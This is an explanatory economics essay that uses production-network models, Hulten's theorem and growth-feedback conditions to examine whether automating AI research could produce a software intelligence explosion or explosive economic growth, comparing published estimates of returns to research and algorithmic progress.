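Neither today's weights nor a second-order correction is reliable for very large changes. In *Tail Risk in Production Networks*, Dew-Becker (2023) therefore studied what happens as a shock grows without limit. He found that ln Y approaches a straight line. Its slope depends only on which industries supply which and whether each elasticity is above or below one, not on the exact elasticities or how much each industry buys. Where inputs are complements, large losses spread from suppliers to their customers, but large gains eventually have no further effect on the customers.

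Industries of similar size can differ in importance. Restaurants and electricity are about equally large in normal times, but when Americans cut their spending on restaurants and hotels by 40 per cent in the first half of 2020, the economy suffered much less than it would have from a similar cut in electricity. Dew-Becker estimated the effect of an extreme loss in each US industry, and these effects had a correlation of only about 60 per cent with the industries' sales shares.

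In the laboratory, his result means that progress from faster coding alone has a ceiling whenever σ is below one. But the height of the ceiling depends on the exact value of σ, and can be 25 for one value and 1.43 for another. So we can't tell whether the ceiling is low enough to matter just from knowing that tasks are complements.

### Sixty-six years of shifting weights

The same arithmetic applies to slow changes that add up. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did in 1948, while factories have become far more productive. If people still want haircuts, a growing share of spending goes to work that hasn't become more productive, and overall productivity growth slows. William Baumol described this effect in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

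Baqaee and Farhi measured the first-order rule's error for the United States between 1948 and 2014. They added up each industry's productivity growth twice, first with weights updated every year and then with the 1948 weights throughout. Total productivity grew by 68 per cent with the updated weights, but would have grown by 87 per cent with the 1948 weights. The first-order rule, applied in 1948 with perfect knowledge of every industry's future productivity, would therefore have overstated growth by 19 percentage points.

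Complementarity explains only part of the drag. As people get richer, they also choose to spend more on services such as health care and education, and the calculation includes the effect of that shift. Only the part due to complementarity is a good guide for the laboratory. Even so, the US record is useful evidence that weights change enough to matter, and a second-order approximation came close to the true total.

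The drag from AI may be much smaller over the next decade. Filippucci and colleagues projected AI's productivity gains for 65 US industries and found that AI could raise total productivity growth by up to 0.9 percentage points a year. Uneven gains across industries reduced this figure only slightly if consumers could substitute fairly easily between industries' products or if workers and capital could move.

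That doesn't conflict with the large corrections in the laboratory example. Filippucci and colleagues assumed that AI raises productivity by 30 per cent in the tasks it affects, a figure they considered conservative. The second-order term grows with the square of the logarithmic gain, so for a given task it is about 77 times as large for a tenfold gain as for a 30 per cent gain, while the first-order term is only about nine times as large. Ignoring the second-order term can therefore be reasonable when AI helps people draft letters somewhat faster, but it can cause large errors when AI writes nearly all the code.

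### When spending doesn't measure value

So far, we have assumed that coding's 30 per cent share of spending reflects its true importance. If the laboratory spends inefficiently, that assumption can be wrong, and the rule can fail even for a 1 per cent gain.

Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, extended Hulten's theorem to economies with markups, taxes and other distortions. If labour is the only basic input, their result is

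d ln Y / d ln Aₖ = D̃ₖ − d ln Λ / d ln Aₖ,

where D̃ₖ is producer k's Domar weight calculated from its customers' costs instead of their revenues, and Λ is the share of income that goes to labour.

The first term corrects for markups further down the chain. Suppose a firm sells a part for $50 to another firm, which resells it to households for $100. The supplier's sales are half of final output, so the usual weight is 0.5. But if the supplier makes 1 per cent more parts from the same inputs, households get 1 per cent more, so the right weight is 1. Similarly, if a chip designer charges far more than its costs, sales figures understate the importance of the firms that supply it.

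The second term measures whether inputs move to better uses. Producers with high markups sell too little, so the economy gains when workers move to them, and a falling labour share shows that this is happening. The term is zero in an efficient economy, but in a distorted one moving workers has a first-order effect, and σ matters even for tiny changes.

Baqaee and Farhi estimated that removing markups in the United States would raise productivity by about 15 per cent, compared with a famous 1954 estimate of 0.1 per cent. They warn that the data are imperfect and that they had to fill in many gaps. According to *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), costly debt can matter too, because it lets even a sector with a small Domar weight have a large effect on welfare.

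A laboratory doesn't charge itself markups, but giving a task too few people has the same effect as a high markup on that task. For a laboratory with one kind of input that can move freely, Baqaee and Farhi's formula works out to a simple average. The effect of a 1 per cent gain in coding is

σ × (coding's true weight) + (1 − σ) × (coding's share of spending),

if the laboratory goes on misjudging coding by the same proportion.

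Suppose the lab employs too many programmers, perhaps because it hired them before AI could code well. The last dollar it spends on coding buys half as much research as the last dollar spent elsewhere. Coding still takes 30 per cent of spending, but its true weight is only 0.18. With σ at 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in coding raises research by 0.24 per cent rather than 0.30. Part of that gain comes from moving surplus programmers to tasks that need them. If the last dollar spent on coding instead buys twice as much research as the last dollar spent elsewhere, the true weight is 0.46 and the gain is 0.38 per cent.

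If tasks are close substitutes, improving a task that already has too many people can even do harm, because the task becomes more attractive and draws in still more of them. Baqaee and Farhi show that in an extreme case total output falls.

Nobody outside a laboratory can tell whether it spends too much or too little on coding, and its managers may not know either. Distorted prices therefore make the first-order rule less certain without biasing it consistently up or down. Curvature, however, makes the rule overestimate the gain when tasks are complements, and the error is large for a tenfold speed-up. With σ at 0.5 and inputs fixed, research would double, as the logarithmic rule predicts, only if coding's true weight were about 0.55. The last dollar spent on coding would then have to buy nearly three times as much research as the last dollar spent on anything else. A laboratory would have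 good reason to notice such a large misallocation, so the rule most likely overestimates the gain from a one-off speed-up of complementary tasks.

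## When does AI that improves AI research keep accelerating?

Hulten's theorem can approximate what one speed-up in coding does to a laboratory's research output. It can't show whether a larger or smaller speed-up will follow, because it takes productivity as given. Predicting that requires a rule for how research effort turns into better technology.

### How research turns into progress

Economists usually use a rule that Charles Jones proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), now known as the ideas production function:

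dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is research effort, which went up when coding got faster, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more people working at the same time. It is usually below one because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6, doubling research effort raises the pace of improvement by 52 per cent.

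The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate,

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β).

With β at 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent unless research effort rises. One reason, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is that AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

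The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, or how many times a laboratory's technology doubles each time its cumulative research effort doubles. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2.

Now suppose a laboratory's staff is growing steadily and a new coding tool doubles its research effort once. Technology's growth rate jumps by 52 per cent, then drifts back to where it was as improvements get harder to find. Technology ends up about 2.3 times (2^1.2) as advanced as it would have been without the tool, and it keeps that lead. A one-off multiplier of any size affects the growth rate only temporarily.

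### When AI does all the research

The result is different if better algorithms supply the research effort. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

g = k · A^(λ−β),

where k is another constant. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above one, growth speeds up as technology advances. If r is below one, growth slows down. If r is exactly one, technology grows exponentially at a constant rate.

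Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Two cases with similar numbers lead in opposite directions:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | About 7% less | About 7% more |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one year | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | Twice as high | Half as high |

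Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, so the difference builds up slowly. But in the first case the doubling times shrink towards zero, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 15 years. No real technology can do that, so r has to fall eventually.

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that happens while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens after AI has taken over all of a company's AI research. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median guess is that this would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. After this one-off speed-up, r determines whether the pace rises or falls.

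The strength of the acceleration depends on more than r. Davidson and Houlden's median r is also 1.2, but they treat computing power for experiments as a second input to research and hold it constant, which halves the effect of extra researchers. In their model, each doubling at first takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 7 per cent.

### Loops multiply and add

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that applies both in the extreme case of full automation and while people still do part of the research. They draw AI development as a graph in which every arrow has an elasticity. The elasticities along a loop multiply, as in the earlier example, and the results for separate loops add up. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1 per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1 per cent in total, with people and chips held fixed.

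They apply this test to a series of increasingly rich models, starting with Jones's. His model has a single loop, from existing algorithms to new ones, with strength 1 − β. This strength is above one only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors suggests that each discovery makes the next one harder.

The next model adds AI capability. If a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI e₁ per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by e₂ per cent, the condition is

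(1 − β) + e₁·e₂ > 1, or more simply e₁·e₂ > β.

Research keeps accelerating only if the loop through AI is stronger than the drag from ideas getting harder to find. In the earlier invented example, the loop's strength was 0.3, which would be too weak if β were 0.5. When AI does all the research, the loop's strength is λ, so the condition is again that r must be above one.

Adding data and the different uses of computing power leaves the condition unchanged, but the elasticities can then fall as one input runs short, so a laboratory that meets the condition this year could fail to meet it next year.

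When Cunningham and colleagues add a distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, only the narrow ones appear in the test for algorithms. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the loops must be strong enough to offset any weakening of the link between better algorithms and broad capabilities.

Another version of the model produces growth spurts. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Limited room for improvement has a similar effect. If software already runs a chip at 50 per cent of its possible speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

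The last extension adds the slower loops that run through revenue and investment.

### What the estimates of r rest on

Nobody has yet observed a laboratory where AI does all the research, so researchers infer r from history. They usually divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Ege Erdil and colleagues did this for chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly software had improved in several domains with how quickly research inputs had grown, and argued that an explosion was plausible. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r separately for computer vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares these results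 with its own:

| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Four measures of efficiency, staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
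| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above one, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above one. The estimates also aren't independent, since several use the same computer vision data.

Davidson and Houlden's figure shows how much depends on judgement. They start from an estimate that the efficiency of training vision models doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input, and then adjust it:

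1. More efficient training also makes it possible to train a more capable model. They guess that this doubles the benefit, which raises r to 2.8.
2. Developers improve models after the main training run as well, for example by fine-tuning them. This raises r to about 4.
3. Past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, while the scenario holds it fixed. This lowers r to 3.
4. Past researchers could also look for easy gains at each new scale of hardware. OpenAI's measurement at a fixed level of capability found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with 9 months in the original data, so r falls to 1.7.
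5. Returns will probably worsen as software approaches its limits. Allowing for this up to 2030 brings r down to 1.2.

The final estimate of r is close to the initial one only because large adjustments roughly cancel out. Without the two upward adjustments, r would be about 0.6 even before the final step. Those two are reasonable in principle, since more capable AI should be more useful to research than extra copies of a weaker model, but their size is much less certain. For the first, toy machine learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

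The growth of research effort is just as hard to estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers almost as fast, which gives an r of 1.07. If computing power for experiments also counts as research effort, r falls to about 0.8 on the same evidence. r exceeds one in 56 per cent of the paper's simulations, which vary both growth rates.

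This way of calculating r is exact only if technology has been growing at a constant rate. If progress has been speeding up, it gives too low a value, because the benefits of recent hiring haven't fully arrived. The value could also be too high, because researchers and computing power have grown together, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on having more chips.

Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

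### How fast are algorithms improving?

The ratio's numerator is also disputed. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models to estimate how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given performance had fallen in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and in a separate paper estimated efficiency gains from the falling price of using open models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published designs and datasets.

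Other researchers have tried to include improvements made after pretraining. Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) produced one such estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the research organisation Epoch AI published a much higher one in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and colleagues, combines many tests into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI explains that the method then uses data on training compute to distinguish gains due to more computing power from those due to better software.

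| What researchers measured | Source | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1 times |
| Small open models, 2019–2025 | Patel and Han | About 1.9 times |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 times |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed test score | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2 times |
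| All stages of development | Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times |
| Combined scale of capability | Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 6 times |
| All stages of development | Epoch AI | 10 times |

At 2.7 times a year, a thousandfold gain takes about seven years. At 10 times a year, it takes three.

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. Pretraining alone should improve more slowly than the whole process. The gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but found that a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale.

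If new algorithms always needed bigger training runs, an intelligence explosion on fixed chips would face a serious problem. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. They also suggest a reason to doubt this extreme case. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to get larger, and with a fixed stock of chips they would have reason to look for different ones.

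In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the effect is real but probably small. He thinks AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow much less in a few months than in a decade, so these measurements would include little of the gain that comes from scale. He cannot confirm this without the companies' data, which he asks them to publish.

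Recent evidence from inside one company favours the higher rates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. Outside researchers usually credit algorithms with whatever progress computing power can't explain, so overestimating computing power leads them to underestimate algorithmic progress.

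Faster algorithmic progress doesn't necessarily mean a higher r, though. Research effort has probably grown faster than the number of staff, because AI now does more of the work. To calculate r, we would need to know how fast algorithms improved and how fast research effort grew at the same company over the same period.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough attempt to answer this with public data. They split the effect of capability on the pace of improvement into two steps, from capability to research effort and from research effort to progress. If u is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent rise in capability, then e₂ = λ·u, and the condition e₁·e₂ > β becomes

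r · u · e₁ > 1.

They set r at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, which means roughly 15 per cent more research effort per point.

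Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive. There is no direct evidence on whether it does, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Meeting it over the whole period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

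The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own work. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up all of research by the same amount. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise in the benefit per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think has been increasing.

The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while research inputs tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. If efficiency has grown only 2.5-fold, the threshold is 18 per cent. The calculation doesn't settle whether the loop is already strong enough, but it does show which measurements would. Two of the paper's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

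### Why an acceleration might fizzle out

AI research may pass the test at first and fail it later. Cunningham and colleagues point to data as a possible limit, along with shortages of computing power. Patel and Han's experiment makes a data limit more plausible, because better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from filtering pretraining text may be available only once. But AI can help produce material for later stages of training, so data could also become part of the loop.

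AI may also run out of improvements it knows how to find. METR tested this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on a task that people had already worked on heavily, so it is weak evidence of what a better model could find.

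Even without other obstacles, there is a limit to how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations. If training an AI that can take over AI research needs 10²⁸ operations, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They think human learning is far from the limit too, partly because people don't live long enough to learn from much data, and they estimate that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten in total. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit. With their median values, progress speeds up until efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten, then begins to slow.

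## What changes when software, chips and the economy feed one another?

The condition that r must be above one assumes a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and colleagues, drops that assumption and combines the software loop with loops through chip technology and the wider economy. They find that loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together.

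In the model, growth is explosive if its rate keeps rising. Such growth can end in a singularity, a date on which output becomes infinite. Infinite output is impossible in reality, so the date is best read as a rough sign of how soon growth would run into limits that the model leaves out.

### Sums that converge and sums that don't

The Leontief inverse adds up rounds of suppliers, I + A + A² + …, and the total is finite only if the rounds eventually shrink. The test for this is the spectral radius, the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In a table like Leontief's, it is the ratio between successive rounds once that ratio settles. For the wheat and cloth economy it is 0.43, so each round of orders ends up 43 per cent as large as the one before. Every workable economy has a spectral radius below one, because producers use up their inputs.

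Davidson and colleagues instead use a matrix of growth spillovers, B. Each entry is the number of percentage points by which one sector's long-run growth rises when another sector's growth is one point higher. The total effect of an outside push to growth is the push multiplied by (I − B)⁻¹, a matrix with the same form as the Leontief inverse. But nothing keeps the spectral radius of B below one, since using an idea doesn't use it up.

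Take two equal sectors, software and chips, and suppose that something outside the model raises software's growth by one percentage point.

| Spillover in each direction | Rise in software growth | Rise in chip growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Someone who studied software alone and held chips fixed would find a rise of one point regardless of the size of the spillovers. That is half the total effect when spillovers are 0.5 and a tenth when they are 0.9.

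Small errors in measuring the spillovers also matter more near the threshold. Raising the spillovers from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising them from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20.

At a spillover of one, the inverse does not exist. Above one, each round of responses is larger than the last, so the two sectors have no steady growth rate to settle at. The formula still gives a number in this case (−10 for a spillover of 1.1), but the minus sign does not mean that growth is negative.

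### Which technologies learn from which

Input-output tables don't measure these spillovers, because they record purchases and most learning between fields involves no purchase. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) instead uses citations among more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities. If chip patents often cite chemistry patents, the paper's innovation network has a strong link from chemistry to chips.

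A field is central in this network if other fields build on it, especially fields that are central themselves. Among 131 technology classes, medical science, computing and semiconductors ranked near the top. Within each country, the innovation network was only weakly correlated with the input-output network.

Citation links might reflect only that two fields are growing at the same time. To check, Liu and Ma used tax changes that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. Innovation in a field responded to earlier innovation in the fields it cites, but not to earlier innovation in the fields that cite it. These spillovers were also much stronger along citation links than along input-output links.

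Prices are distorted here because a company that makes a discovery isn't paid for everything other companies learn from it. Liu and Ma estimate that the United States spends too little on semiconductor research compared with other fields, and that dividing its research effort in the best way would be worth as much to Americans as 8 per cent more consumption every year. So chip research can matter far more for growth than its share of spending suggests.

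But their model rules out explosive growth by assumption. A fixed number of scientists does all the research, and the spillovers into each field are citation shares that add up to one. The spillover matrix therefore has a spectral radius of exactly one, which with a fixed workforce produces steady exponential growth. These assumptions are reasonable for studying how to divide scientists among fields, which is their question. Davidson and colleagues let AI do some of the research, so spillovers in their model get stronger as automation spreads.

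Patents are also a poor guide to links inside AI companies, which keep many of their algorithms secret. Liu and Ma's network is good evidence that chips matter to research in other fields, but it can't show how much a new training method helps the next one.

### The explosion condition, term by term

The supply of AI labour grows for three reasons. Better software gets more work out of each chip, better chip technology gets more computing power for each dollar, and a bigger economy has more dollars to spend on chips. So

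growth of AI labour = growth of software + growth of chip technology + growth of output.

Each item on the right depends in turn on AI labour. If AI performs a share f of a sector's research tasks and σ is one, then 1 per cent more AI labour raises the sector's research effort by f per cent and, in the long run, its technology by r·f per cent.

Putting these together gives a simplified version of the condition for explosive growth:

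f₁·r₁ + f₂·r₂ + f₃·r₃/w + f₄ > 1.

Here f₁ to f₄ are the automated shares of software research, hardware research, research in the rest of the economy, and the production of goods and services. Labour's share of income is w.

The first term is the software loop from the previous section, except that AI may now do only part of the research. The second is the hardware loop, in which AI helps improve chips and better chips run more AI. Together they form the technological loop.

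The other two terms work through the economy. In the third, AI improves technologies such as medicines or machine tools, which raises output and so pays for more chips. Higher output also pays for more ordinary machinery, which raises output again, and dividing by w accounts for this. Hulten had measured the same effect for the postwar United States. If labour earns 60 per cent of income, dividing by w makes the third term 1.67 times as large.

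The fourth term covers AI workers producing goods and services directly, which requires no discoveries. If AI did all of production and no research, the sum would be exactly one. Machines would then make more machines, and growth could be much faster without exploding. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income.

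The sum on the left is the spectral radius of the whole network, which is easy to calculate because all the sectors use the same kind of AI labour. Davidson and colleagues also state the condition in dollars. Growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

### Why 13 per cent can be enough

They take the returns to research from historical data. For software, they use the finding by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year. For the rest, they use estimates from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

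| Sector | Returns to research, r | Cumulative research needed to double the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | Twice as much |
| Chip hardware | About 5 | 15% more |
| Rest of the economy | 0.32 | Almost nine times as much |

If labour earns 60 per cent of income and AI performs the same share f of tasks everywhere, the four terms add up to (1 + 5 + 0.53 + 1)·f, or about 7.5f. Growth explodes once f passes 13 per cent, the main threshold Davidson and colleagues report. The simplified condition also reproduces their other thresholds.

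| Where AI performs tasks | Sum of the terms | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 7.5f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | About 100% |

Suppose that AI does 15 per cent of the tasks in software and hardware research and none elsewhere. The software loop alone has a strength of 0.15, which would multiply a push to growth by 1.2. The hardware loop alone has a strength of 0.75, which would multiply the push by 4. Together the loops have a strength of 0.9, which would multiply the push by 10, so studying either alone would miss most of the effect.

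Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the sum when AI does the same share of tasks everywhere. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating a task in hardware research brings explosive growth closer by about ten times as much as automating a task in producing final goods. In the simplified condition, automating a hardware research task does about nine times as much as automating a task in research that improves production, and five times as much as automating a task in production itself. A forecast based on Domar weights would largely miss this because chip research is such a small part of world spending.

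Growth also speeds up well before the threshold for explosive growth. By one calculation, automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive.

These are shares of all the work in a sector. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't mean f₁ is 0.8, because the work also includes choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Thirteen per cent of tasks in the rest of the economy includes a good deal of physical work.

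The 13 per cent threshold refers to jobs replaced by AI, not by just any machine. Older machines already count towards capital's share of income, and because capital has diminishing returns, adding more of them leads only to steady growth. AI labour differs because research keeps making it cheaper and better, and AI can take part in that research.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector, and the model reached a singularity within six years.

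The simplified condition shows why 5 per cent is enough. Full automation makes the software term about 1, which is roughly at the threshold. The other three terms add 0.05 × 6.53, or 0.33, for a total of 1.33. With that much automation elsewhere, growth would explode as long as r for software was above 0.67. All the central estimates of r in the previous section, from 0.83 to 1.89, are above that value, although several of the ranges extend below it.

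Even past the threshold, a singularity may be far off. Suppose a technology grows at a continuous rate g, and each 1 per cent improvement in it raises g by m per cent. The formula then gives a singularity after 1/(m·g) years. If m is 0.1, a technology that starts by tripling every year would get there in about nine years, while an economy that starts at 3 per cent annual growth would take over three hundred. Davidson and colleagues say it may take "many decades" if the loops are only just strong enough.

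The six-year result is therefore fast partly because AI is already improving quickly. It also assumes that software research is fully automated and doesn't predict when that will happen. Davidson and colleagues call the calibration illustrative and note that it leaves out bottlenecks, so the result shows how the loops can combine and isn't a forecast.

### Weights that don't stay fixed

The thresholds depend on σ being one. When it is, the automated tasks keep the same weight however plentiful AI labour becomes, so a loop strong enough to pass a threshold today will still pass it later.

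If σ is 0.5, the weight of AI's tasks shrinks quickly. If AI starts with 13 per cent of a sector's tasks and AI labour becomes ten times as plentiful, their weight falls to 1.5 per cent, and the loops weaken too. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

So the 13 per cent threshold is a kind of first-order estimate. It accounts for feedback over time, which Hulten's theorem leaves out, but it still uses fixed weights. We can use it to judge whether growth would start to accelerate at a given level of automation, but not whether the acceleration would last if automation then stopped.

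The returns to research may not stay fixed either. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions this, because extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results. The number of human researchers has grown slowly enough for fields to find new projects for them. AI could multiply that number far faster, and a shortage of useful parallel work may then delay an explosion, even if it doesn't prevent one.

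### How much rests on Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or roughly 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the research effort behind it had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, or about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the value of 5 for hardware.

This value may be too high for the next decade. Chip makers can't shrink transistors forever, and the calculation credits researchers with past progress that also relied on increasingly expensive factories and equipment. On the other hand, counting transistors misses gains from designing chips specifically for AI. The loop depends on how much AI work a dollar's worth of chips can do, and the history of Moore's law is only indirect evidence about that.

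Lower values for hardware change the thresholds considerably:

| Returns in hardware | All sectors | Software and hardware research | Hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

The disputed value of r for software matters little when AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector. Raising it from 0.83 to 1.89 lowers the main threshold only from 14 to 12 per cent. The value matters much more when AI automates only software research. Automating 53 per cent of that research would be enough if r is 1.89, but even full automation would not be if r is 0.83.

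The six-year scenario is less sensitive to hardware, because most of its feedback comes from software. If the returns in hardware were 1, the sum would still be 1.13, so growth would still explode, but it would take longer because the loops would be weaker.

### Who pays for the chips?

The economic loop works only if extra output turns into extra computing power. Davidson and colleagues assume that people save and invest a fixed share of output, as many growth models do. But if returns on chips became very high, investors would probably put more money into them, which would strengthen the loop.

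*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a model called GATE that lets investment respond this way. In GATE, AI speeds up growth more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected and justifies much larger investments. The original model could therefore be too cautious because it assumes fixed saving.

But investment can't keep outgrowing the economy. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, partly because companies have spent a larger share of their money on it. If this spending started at 1 per cent of output and its share doubled every year, it would take up the whole economy in less than seven years. Cunningham and colleagues describe this worry as running "out of GDP", since productivity may not rise fast enough to keep paying for more AI research.

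They write the condition in a way that shows where the money matters. As before, e₁ is the effect of algorithms on AI capability, and e₂ is the effect of capability on the search for better algorithms. Let e₃ be the percentage rise in output when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. If computing power and data grow in proportion to output, the acceleration sustains itself when

e₁·e₂/β + e₃·(t + d) + e₁·e₃·(x + k)/β > 1.

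Here t and d are the effects of training compute and data on capability, while x and k are the effects of compute for experiments and compute for AI workers on algorithmic progress. The first part is the software loop. The second is the loop in which revenue pays for bigger training runs and more data, and it needs no new algorithms. The third is the loop in which revenue pays for more research.

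With the earlier invented values of 0.5 for e₁, 0.6 for e₂ and 0.5 for β, the software loop has a strength of 0.6, which is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. If e₃ is 0.3, t and d add up to 0.6, and x and k add up to 0.8, then the second part is 0.18 and the third is 0.24. The total is 1.02, just enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Nobody has yet put real numbers into this condition. It requires five elasticities that the software loop doesn't, and there is little direct evidence on e₃. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's feedback was below the threshold, but they left out the economic loops, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

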